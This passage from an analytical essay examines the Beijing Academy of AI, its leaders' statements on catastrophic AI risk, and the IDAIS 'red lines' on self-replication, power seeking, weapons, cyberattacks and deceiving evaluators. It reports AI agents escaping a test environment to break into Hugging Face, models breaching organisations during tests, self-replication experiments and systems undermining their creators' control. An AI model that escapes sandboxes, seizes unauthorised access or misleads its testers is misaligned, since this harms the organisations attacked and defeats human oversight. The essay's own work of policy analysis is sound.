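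The city government summarised Mayor Yin Yong's speech in detail but left out both scientists' arguments. Yin promised to attract talent, bring AI into more industries and make Beijing a global centre for open-source AI. In the city's summary, he did not mention safety. The conference's four official themes were basic theory, applications, industrial innovation and the "sustainable development" of AI, and only the last leaves obvious room for catastrophic risk. BAAI gave the subject more exposure than the themes did by inviting Bengio to the plenary session, since people who would never choose a safety forum still attend the opening.

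### June 2026: cryptography and self-improving machines

Two Americans addressed the opening on 12 June 2026. Whitfield Diffie, who shared a Turing Award for inventing the basis of modern cryptography, came to Beijing in person, and Barto spoke by video. The US listing had therefore not stopped well-known American scientists from taking part. But none of the speakers BAAI publicised in 2026 came from an American AI company, whereas the guests in 2023 had included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Hugging Face and Midjourney. The listing may be one reason. Growing rivalry between American and Chinese developers is another, and would probably have kept some American companies away even without the listing.

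Diffie spoke about security in the narrower sense. He called cryptography the most rigorously developed part of information security and thought AI could help people test cryptographic systems. He predicted that by 2050 or earlier, machines will be doing everything and people will find that they cannot manage without them. In a conversation with Li Chaozhuo, who studies AI security at BAAI, he was optimistic, saying that people and AI would come to understand each other better.

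That forecast could just as easily support pessimism. Nobody can safely switch off a machine that everyone depends on, so complete dependence would be one way to lose control, even if no machine ever resisted. Li works on AI security and could have raised this, but Liu Sitong's account of the conversation includes only Diffie's optimism.

Barto told the audience that reinforcement learning would be central to autonomous AI systems that improve themselves. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, also discussed recursive self-improvement with the researchers Zhu Jun and Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi's model team and Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. This process is central to many fears about catastrophe, because each generation could arrive before people had finished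 testing the last one.

According to BAAI, the participants agreed that self-evolving AI might become a "catalyst for future advances". BAAI did not report that anyone called it dangerous. Its press release was meant to promote the event and may well have left out objections, but it still shows that BAAI chose to publicise the enthusiasm.

Risk did come up elsewhere that day, in a live podcast recorded by Huang Tiejun and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. They discussed the opportunities and dangers of letting large numbers of autonomous agents act in the real world, and how human civilisation and AI might coexist.

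Safety was still on the programme in 2026, but it was less prominent than in 2023. BAAI listed it among the conference's subjects, along with world models, agents, robots, education and computing hardware, but Liu Sitong's list of "frontier topics" leaves it out. A single forum on safety would have been one of 25. In 2023, China Policy and Global Times described AI risk or alignment as a special focus of the whole event, and Altman, Russell and Hinton warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2026, BAAI mentioned that Altman had once spoken at its conference, but not that he had spoken about safety.

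### Competition from Shanghai

Safety researchers now have a larger venue in Shanghai, the World AI Conference, held every July. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024 and 2025. At the 2024 conference, Shanghai's party secretary announced a declaration on global AI governance.

Concordia AI, which had co-hosted the 2023 safety forum in Beijing, held a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. The guests included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had also taken part in the 2023 BAAI Conference (Concordia AI, 2024). Concordia AI held another forum in 2025, and by then the Shanghai conference had become a hub for workshops and policy meetings on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

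A safety researcher can speak to the engineers who build the models in Beijing, but Shanghai offers better access to ministers and foreign delegations, so anyone who wants a government to act will probably prefer Shanghai. In its analysis of CnAISDA, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) chose the Shanghai conference as an early test of how seriously China's top leaders would engage. It expected innovation and economic growth to remain their immediate priority, which was also the mayor's message in Beijing that June.

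## What the academy's leaders have said about catastrophic risk

Foreign scientists have used BAAI's conference to warn Chinese engineers about advanced AI, and BAAI's own leaders have also taken positions on the danger. Huang Tiejun, now its chairman, has been writing since 2015 about machines that surpass people. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman, said in 2024 that AI could lead to human extinction. Wang Zhongyuan, the current president, has signed two joint statements on catastrophic risk but talks in public mostly about technology.

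According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials want them to promote, but they have much more freedom on questions that the leadership has not settled. The essay argues that their warnings are probably not meant to fool foreigners, because most appeared in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It argues that vanity is a more plausible motive, since some experts may want to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists, and that this is likelier when someone's interest is recent and thin. By that test, Huang is the most convincing of the three, and Wang is the hardest to judge.

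### Huang Tiejun's superbrain

In 2015, three years before BAAI opened, Huang published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one, either as a physical device that imitates the brain or as a simulation. He argued that machines have faster parts than brains and a growing supply of data to learn from. They can also run without rest, work together in any number and improve themselves repeatedly. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them.

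Huang expected a superbrain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than human beings, and he thought people might escape the limits of their bodies and merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

Unlike most people who warn about loss of control, Huang seems to have thought in 2015 that it might not be a disaster, depending on what the machine was like, and that people might gain by joining the machine. He has kept some of that hope, and has since described the "core mission" of artificial general intelligence as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines spreading into space while people watch over the Earth.

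He expressed more worry in a 2021 paper with six colleagues. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to what they called the "uncontrollability of consciousness". They proposed studying AI systems more closely, aligning and controlling them, and setting standards for their design, training and data. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that this list resembles Western ones but that the reasoning behind it is often confused.

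Much of the confusion comes from the word "consciousness." One passage calls for machines that learn how to learn and develop a consciousness like that of human beings. Elsewhere, the paper treats consciousness as the quality that would let a machine evade human control. Read literally, it recommends building the kind of machine it warns about, though the word probably means something different in each place.

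Their plan for giving machines human values has a similar problem. They first call evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, a "feasible route". In the next paragraph they conclude that this would be extremely difficult and that only whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in a computer, could reproduce the human system of values. That conclusion favors Huang's own field, brain-inspired computing. But even a perfect copy would also have human faults, and it would run on hardware that Huang considers superior.

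After ChatGPT appeared, Huang said AI was frightening because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. He distinguished sudden risks from slow ones. The first atomic bomb alarmed everyone at once, whereas pollution from chemical fertilisers built up over years and was hard to measure. He counted the flood of poor machine-written text among the slow risks. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and much faster, and he asked what would be left for people to do.

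### From a pause to stronger shields

In March 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to every AI laboratory. The signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked for a verifiable pause, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Less dangerous AI research could continue.

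*Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, an April 2023 study of Chinese reactions to the letter, notes that other professionals in China signed it besides Huang.

The letter required little of BAAI, which almost certainly had nothing more powerful than GPT-4. BAAI could comply without changing its plans, and it released WuDao 3.0 less than three months later. In practice, Huang was asking his American competitors to wait. He had been thinking about the danger for eight years, so there is no reason to doubt his concern, but his signature doesn't show what he would have given up to reduce that danger.

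By mid-2025 Huang had come to favor stronger defenses over restraining AI's capabilities. Asked in an interview whether making AI more capable contradicted making it safe, he answered that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. He also claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had launched several major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model.

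He was probably playing on the Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, which joins the characters for spear and shield. The word comes from an old story in which a merchant boasts that his spear can pierce anything and that nothing can pierce his shield. A bystander asks what would happen if the spear struck the shield, and the merchant has no answer.

Huang's image of a spear and a shield works fairly well for misuse. If a model can find flaws in software, for example, defenders can use it to repair them before attackers exploit them. The image works less well for loss of control, because the AI system is then the attacker. Using another AI system as the shield raises the same problem of trust as Altman's scalable oversight. Defenses are also not much use if they arrive a year after the threat, and a six-month pause could have helped the people building them.

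Elsewhere Huang called for investing as much in responding to the risks as in developing AI, though he doubted that anyone would do it.

### Zhang Hongjiang's 10 to 15 per cent

Zhang was more cautious at first. He told WIRED in 2023 that BAAI had concentrated on more immediate risks and would now do more on alignment, and added that smarter models can be safer. This is true of some failures, because a more capable model better understands what its user wants and so makes fewer mistakes. But it is also more useful to a criminal, and better at hiding what it is doing if its training has led it to do so.

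That October he attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), lists him as a co-author of the resulting statement. The statement called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled development of frontier AI from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity".

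He went further in March 2024, two weeks after signing a second IDAIS statement in Beijing. In a round table published by the Chinese media platform Intellectuals, he said at least 10 or 15 per cent of spending on AI research and development should go to safety and security, because AI might cause human extinction. He said makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research money on safety. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, called his remarks that month probably his strongest public statement on AI safety until then. Concordia AI believed he had not publicly proposed a minimum share before. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua had already supported one.

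Both men had signed IDAIS statements that called for a larger share, about a third of research spending. A developer that followed Zhang's proposal would spend 11 to 18 yuan on safety for every 100 yuan it spent on other research. Under the IDAIS proposal it would spend about 50, and at the nuclear rate Zhang cited it would spend 1,900.

Zhang may have thought that companies would ignore a demand for a third, and a floor of 10 per cent would probably still have been a large increase for most of them. His nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers have known for decades how to get electricity from a reactor and most of the remaining research concerns safety. AI developers are still learning what their systems can do, so they would spend a smaller share on safety even if they were just as careful.

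A company could also meet a fixed share by counting commercially useful work as safety research, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. Zhang's proposal would need a definition of safety research and an outside auditor. In the newsletter's account, he offered neither and did not give BAAI's own share.

He also wanted all future AI models to pass a safety or security certification, and he supported open-source development, partly because outsiders can verify and review open systems more easily. These positions are compatible only if certification comes before release, because a developer cannot recall an open model to correct a mistake.

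### Zhang's warning in September 2026

By September 2026 Zhang was working mainly as an investor. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* is based on an interview he gave during a forum in Singapore. The article describes him as still serving as BAAI's founding chairman, but that title is honorary, since Huang now chairs the board.

Zhang was struck by a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The amount of damage concerned him less than the fact that nobody had designed the model to do harm. He said it could plan its own behaviour "without realizing the risks involved", and suggested that AI may have crossed some red lines.

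His conclusion was stronger than in 2023. He said developers should immediately put their effort into testing models for reliability and security "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities". He no longer thought anyone could rely on countries or companies to restrain themselves, and he wanted cross-border supervision.

Zhang used the nuclear comparison again to explain why AI is harder to supervise. Satellites can photograph a nuclear facility and seismic stations can detect a test, but an AI model is software and leaves far fewer traces. A few state institutions carry out nuclear tests, whereas companies all over the world build AI models and want to sell them. Zhang accepted that if one country paused, another might catch up, but he still considered it wrong to treat AI as a zero-sum contest. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival,"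 he said.

This is unusually direct for a prominent Chinese businessman speaking about national interests, although he did not name China or propose a treaty. He also did not say how an international supervisor could verify that countries keep their promises, a difficulty Altman had admitted in 2023.

His job at Source Code Capital can support either reading of the interview. The firm has stakes in companies that stricter rules could slow down, so he was speaking against his short-term financial interest. But he no longer decides what BAAI builds, so he had less to lose by giving the warning than a serving chairman would have.

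Zhang and Huang have almost reversed their positions. In early 2023 Huang supported a pause, while Zhang talked about immediate risks. By 2026 Zhang wanted to shift effort away from making models more capable, and Huang had said that developers should keep improving their capabilities.

### Wang Zhongyuan's two signatures

Wang has said much less publicly about catastrophic risk. He was already head of BAAI when he signed the Beijing statement on red lines in March 2024, and he signed another statement at the third IDAIS meeting in Venice that September.

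Wang and the other Venice signatories described AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits every country but that no country will supply adequately alone. They asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies through agreements and institutions that could coordinate a response. They also asked developers to give more complete safety guarantees for advanced systems, and called for money for safety research and for ways to check the claims that developers and states make.

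His best-reported remarks since then concern world models, robots and BAAI's software. He also took part in the June 2026 conference's discussion of self-improving AI, which BAAI publicised enthusiastically. The Beijing statement he had signed lists autonomous self-improvement among its red lines. Self-improving AI does not necessarily cross that line, because people could approve and supervise each step. The red line was meant to ensure such oversight, but BAAI's summary does not mention it.

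Wang may differ from Huang and Zhang because of his job as much as his opinions. He has to present BAAI's products, attract staff and keep the city's support, while Huang chairs a board and Zhang has moved on. His silence about catastrophe in a product launch is weak evidence of what he thinks, but it makes BAAI sound less worried in 2026 than it did in 2023, when its president and chairman both talked about alignment.

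### Who signed what

The records are clearest for the IDAIS meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, and IDAIS participant profiles confirm which statements, up to Venice, the three men signed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang as a signatory of the pause letter.

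| Statement | Huang | Zhang | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Signed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No signature found | No signature found | No signature found |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | No | Signed | No |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | No | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | No | No | No |
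| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Hundreds of people, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed the extinction statement (the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*), but none of BAAI's three leaders did. Huang's absence is a little surprising because he had signed the more demanding pause letter only two months earlier.

In Shanghai, the signatories concluded that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and tended to do so. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and international red lines that inspectors could verify. BAAI's absence does not necessarily mean it disagreed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the meeting, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended but was not listed as a signatory. The hosts may also have invited fewer people from Beijing.

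The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, and mentions nobody from BAAI. BAAI was also absent from the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore that May. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, list 14 committee members, five of them from Chinese organisations including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

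It is unclear whether Huang, Zhang or Wang signed either of two other appeals. In one, the Future of Life Institute called in September 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The other is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, who led the work on WuDao, as an initial signatory.

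### What the signatures ask of BAAI

None of these statements binds BAAI. *AI Safety in China #13* noted that the text signed in Beijing by representatives of Zhipu AI and ByteDance contains no binding requirements, so the two companies had not committed themselves to any specific safety measure. The same is true of BAAI, although it helped host the meeting and three of its leaders signed. Their job titles identify them without making BAAI a party to the statement.

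BAAI releases open models, a practice the London signatories warned about. In their text, published by Tsinghua AIR as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they called open releases of frontier models irreversible and the safeguards inside such models fragile. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay. For biology, they recommended removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data, since a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned, but they did not expect this to be enough by itself.

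The charge that BAAI warns about ever larger models while building them was fairer in 2021 than it is in 2026. BAAI can reasonably answer that its models are not at the frontier. It has moved away from competing on size since WuDao 2.0, and a robot model or a system that reads brain recordings is of little use to a terrorist. But its FlagOS software still contributes to the AI race by helping other developers run large models.

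Zhang answers the objection by arguing that open models are easier to inspect, but this argument is good only when inspectors find a fault before release. Huang proposes building shields, which would require BAAI to spend heavily on defence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no sign that BAAI allocates its resources this way, and does not consider it a major producer of safety research. The essay gives more credit to Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai laboratory supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers.

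Wang's answer matters most in practice because he runs BAAI. He signed the Venice statement, under which developers would offer safety guarantees for advanced systems. He could introduce such guarantees at BAAI without waiting for a government, by publishing the tests each model must pass and the results that would stop its release.

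## The March 2024 Beijing dialogue and its five red lines

The March 2024 Beijing statement is more closely tied to BAAI than any other its leaders have signed, because BAAI helped host the meeting. It is also unusually specific. The scientists who met there named five points at which AI developers should stop, whereas the 2019 Beijing AI Principles had asked developers to keep making AI more controllable without naming any such point.

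### Two days at the Summer Palace

Scientists had already discussed red lines in October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, according to Tsinghua AIR (2023), and some of them signed a joint statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that the signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross red lines.

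The politics were favourable that winter. China and 27 other countries had made a broad commitment at Bletchley to deal with the risks of AI, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to start talks on the subject.

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the California non-profit research group FAR.AI, hosted it with BAAI, a non-corporate laboratory that builds large models. IDAIS says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

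On the first day, the participants compared research plans and possible regulations, and agreed on their statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name these officials.

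The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* took the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement" for the forum and its outcomes. This is probably right about the forum, since senior officials were unlikely to meet foreign scientists in Beijing without approval. There is less evidence that they endorsed the outcomes. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, where officials meet foreign experts and business leaders. He said AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but *AI Safety in China #13* found no new official position in his speech.

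### The 24 signatories

Thirteen of the 24 signatories listed by IDAIS came from China. Three were from BAAI: Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the governance scholar Xue Lan came from Tsinghua, and Yang Yaodong runs an alignment group at Peking University. Zeng Yi and the former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying also signed. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, head of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian.

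Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton were the best known of the eleven from abroad. The others included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute. *AI Safety in China #13* also mentions British government officials, but none appear on the list.

Zhang Peng and Li Hang were surprising signatories because neither had expressed much concern about the risks of frontier AI before, and both worked for companies that train large models, so the red lines would apply directly to their products. The Western signatories were academics and people from non-profit organisations, who had no models of their own to restrict. None worked for a leading American developer.

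In English, the statement is called a consensus statement on red lines, but its Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not mention red lines.

### The five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes each red line in one or two sentences. The signatories said the list was not exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings.

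Under the first line, autonomous replication or improvement, a system must not be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor without being asked would cross the line. A company whose model writes code for the next version does not cross it as long as people approve the work and take part.

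It is hard to test whether a system is "able" to copy itself, because one that has never done so may still be able to. Its ability depends partly on the security around it. The same model could fail in a well-guarded data centre and succeed on a customer's poorly secured server. The red line also requires both "approval and assistance", so an engineer's advance approval of a fully automatic improvement process would not be enough.

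Under the next red line, on power seeking, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This covers actions, so the ability alone would not count. Few people would object to an agent that gains some influence by making money for its owner, but an agent that uses the money to rent computers for a purpose of its own has crossed the line. "Unduly" is hard to judge because it depends on what someone allowed the agent to do. Evaluators can check an agent's actions against a written list of permissions, but without one, two careful evaluators could watch the same agent and disagree.

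The third line rules out any system that would "substantially increase" the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction, or that would breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The signatories needed the word "substantially" because even an encyclopedia, or any model that can explain chemistry, increases that ability slightly.

The signatories ruled out any AI system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". They did not specify how large a loss counts as serious, and a loss that would close a small hospital might be trivial for a bank. The word "autonomously" also leaves a large gap, because the red line does not cover attacks in which a criminal directs an AI system through each stage, however much of the work the system does.

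The last line, on deception, covers only a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines. It does not cover a chatbot that flatters its users. The purpose is to protect safety tests, because the results are worthless if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The word "consistently" is therefore odd, since a system might need to deceive its evaluators only once, in the test that decides its release. Consistency is also hard to measure, because evaluators can count only the deceptions they notice.

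### Testing the weapons line

To decide whether a new model crosses the weapons line, an evaluator usually runs a controlled comparison. The evaluator might recruit 200 people without training in biology and give them all a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Experts then grade the answers without knowing who had the model.

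Suppose 10 of 100 people with only the internet pass, and 16 of another 100 with the model. The developer can report an increase of six percentage points, and a critic can report an increase of 60 per cent. Both are correct, and the statement gives no way to choose between them. With groups this small, a gap of that size would also appear by chance about one time in five even if the model didn't help.

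The evaluator also has to decide whom to test, because the statement refers only to "actors" and a model that is useless to beginners might save a trained biologist months. The evaluator must also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing with safeguards is realistic for a model that people reach through a company's website, but not for an open model, because users can remove them.

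The choice of comparison probably matters most. The test measures everything the model adds if the first group may use only the internet, but each new model will seem to add little if that group may also use last year's models. A developer could then release ten models, none of which substantially increases anyone's ability over the previous one, and end up far past the red line. The evaluator would have to fix the comparison at a date before such models existed, and the signatories did not suggest one.

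### The plan for enforcement

The signatories wanted governments to begin by "immediately" registering AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing or capability, but gave no figures. A government can estimate the computing used in training before anyone knows what the finished model will do. Registration would show governments which advanced models exist within their borders and give them ways to stop the distribution of dangerous ones.

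National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. International auditors would check each country's rules against a common standard, and only countries whose rules met it would gain access to global markets. Each government would remain responsible for its own companies. If a country let its developers skip the tests, those developers could lose their customers abroad.

This would put real pressure on a developer that depends on exports, but much less on one that earns most of its money at home in China or the United States. It would put almost none on a laboratory like BAAI, which gives its models away and so has few foreign sales to lose. Every government would also have to trust the auditors, and no such auditing body existed.

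The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a red line. Developers could do this with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In the imaginary trial above, the gap might be due to chance, so the developer would have to run a larger trial or hold the model back. If a regulator had to prove danger instead, the developer could release the model.

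Proving that a model is safe is difficult, though. Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but when a test finds nothing, the evaluator may have asked the wrong question. A mathematical proof of safety would solve this problem, but nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model.

The signatories asked developers and government funders to pay for better methods by putting at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. Zhang Hongjiang soon suggested a minimum of 10 or 15 per cent instead. The signatories also asked for visiting researcher programmes and more safety conferences, which would be far cheaper and easier to arrange.

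### Whether AI systems have crossed the lines

The signatories wanted tests to be ready before there was a serious chance of an AI system crossing a red line. A year later, researchers were reporting results relevant to the first red line. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves. Weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for the skills a system would need to spread by itself in the real world. The institute concluded that the five models it tested were not yet a credible threat, although they managed many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

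These findings are compatible because the Fudan team tested whether a system could copy itself, while the British institute also tested whether it could find the resources to keep copies running. The Beijing wording is closer to the Fudan test, and on a literal reading some systems had crossed the line by early 2025. This is less alarming than it sounds, because people set up the experiments and anyone can copy an open model by downloading it. The wording is probably too broad, since the danger comes from copies that people cannot find or shut down.

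The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the strongest argument for the red line on cyberattacks. OpenAI was testing a large group of agents on hacking tasks at the time. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It said they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

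OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, but the agents chose an outside target themselves, so the attack was autonomous in the relevant sense. It is impossible to tell whether the harm was "serious" without a figure for the losses. But the signatories ruled out the ability to cause serious losses, whether or not a system ever uses it. Agents that can break into a company full of skilled engineers can very probably do expensive damage to a less well-defended one. On that reading, AI systems had crossed the line by July 2026 at the latest. Someone who thinks the line requires an actual attack with a known financial loss could still consider the question open.

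The agents also gained access that nobody had given them, which is undue by most standards. If they used that access only to study a test, they gained little power, so the incident is a weaker example of power seeking than of a cyberattack.

The best evidence on weapons comes from the IDAIS scientists themselves. At their London meeting in April 2026, they wrote that controlled studies had shown "substantial virology uplift" from frontier systems in writing laboratory protocols, compared with the internet alone. In the same statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, they described frontier systems as better than PhD-level experts at tasks relevant to designing pathogens. This language is very close to the wording of the 2024 red line on weapons. However, a virology protocol is not a weapon design, and the signatories did not say that anyone had crossed a red line.

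Deception remains the least certain of the five red lines. The Shanghai signatories of July 2025 gave examples of systems undermining their creators' control. Because these deceptions were caught, they show that a system will try to mislead its makers but cannot establish that it does so consistently.

### What the signatures were worth

The statement binds nobody, which is the most common objection to it. No government signed it, and the executives did not commit their companies. Scientists cannot bind governments, but they can agree on a text that governments may use later. The signatories had that in mind when they recalled how scientists and governments cooperated to prevent nuclear war. That cooperation restrained the two Cold War rivals only when their governments signed treaties, and the Beijing dialogue produced no treaty.

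The objection about the companies is harder to answer. The statement calls on developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, so Zhang Peng and Li Hang could each have published the share his company spends. Neither man is among the signatories in Venice or Shanghai, although Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice. A signature still has some use, because employees, journalists and regulators can remind the company of it.

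One of the signatories has criticised the list. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, called the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why they belong together, though they acknowledged that the statement was a first step. In their scheme, the seriousness of a risk depends on how much of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people and how long recovery takes, and an existential risk is at the maximum on all three.

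By that measure the Beijing list is uneven. A weapon of mass destruction could score high on all three, but a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses might affect one company for a month. One practical reason to include such cyberattacks is that a system able to attack a company unaided has skills that would help it escape human control. The signatories did not make that argument, and a reader of the list alone might reasonably ask why these attacks appear alongside biological weapons.

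The red lines also left out what governments might do with AI. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters suggested banning the use of AI for mass surveillance and for launching nuclear weapons. The Beijing text includes neither ban. Both would have been difficult subjects for a meeting meant to win over Chinese officials, and surveillance was also the main complaint about the Beijing AI Principles.

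Ord, who attended, reported "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). The agreement was real, but words such as "unduly" and "substantially" made it easier to reach because each signatory could imagine a different threshold. The signatories had all accepted an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what other scientists in either country think.

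### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcing the Beijing lines. Participants made the lines somewhat less vague by proposing early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the argument, and a government could require experts to approve it before the developer continued training or released the model.

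IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is a better plan than the one from Beijing. It says that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model, so it also calls for monitoring models after release and shutting them down automatically if they operate outside the conditions they were designed for. The signatories also wanted research into ways for countries to check each other's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips. But they set no thresholds and added no new red lines. Futurism found the statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about.

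Zhang Ya-Qin claimed in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source" for their policies. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him without giving an example, and as a founder of IDAIS he had an interest in presenting its statements as influential. Chinese official documents have since mentioned loss of control, but that doesn't show that the idea came from IDAIS.

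The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the World AI Conference opened there. Twelve of the 24 Beijing signatories signed again. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also signed, which tied the statement more closely to the Chinese state than the Beijing one. The signatories demanded that red lines be verifiable. This was the important addition to the Beijing text, because an inspector cannot verify that a system has not gained power "unduly". They also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

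In January 2026, scholars from China, the United States and other countries launched a research project in Beijing on building a global consensus on AI "guardrails" (Zhang, 2026, *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*).

By the London dialogue in April 2026, the scientists' most urgent concern had shifted from AI systems acting on their own to people misusing them. They warned that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states had had. They listed loss of control near the end of their statement, as one of the broader risks ahead.

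The London text does not use the phrase "red line". Its signatories wanted thresholds for hacking ability set in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not say what those thresholds should be. They gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination.

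## Safety testing and alignment research at the academy

The IDAIS scientists wanted governments and developers to test AI systems against agreed thresholds. BAAI has a testing platform called FlagEval, and in 2026 it launched another, FlagSafe. FlagEval mainly measures how capable large models are, and its safety tests mostly check whether a model will write something it should refuse to write. They provide much less evidence about whether a model could copy itself, break into a network unaided or mislead its testers, though BAAI's leaders signed a statement in 2024 that treated all three as red lines.

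### Seventeen kinds of unsafe answer

FlagEval is open-source and includes a section called "Safety and values", which BAAI divides into 17 categories. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, reproduces BAAI's documentation for the section.

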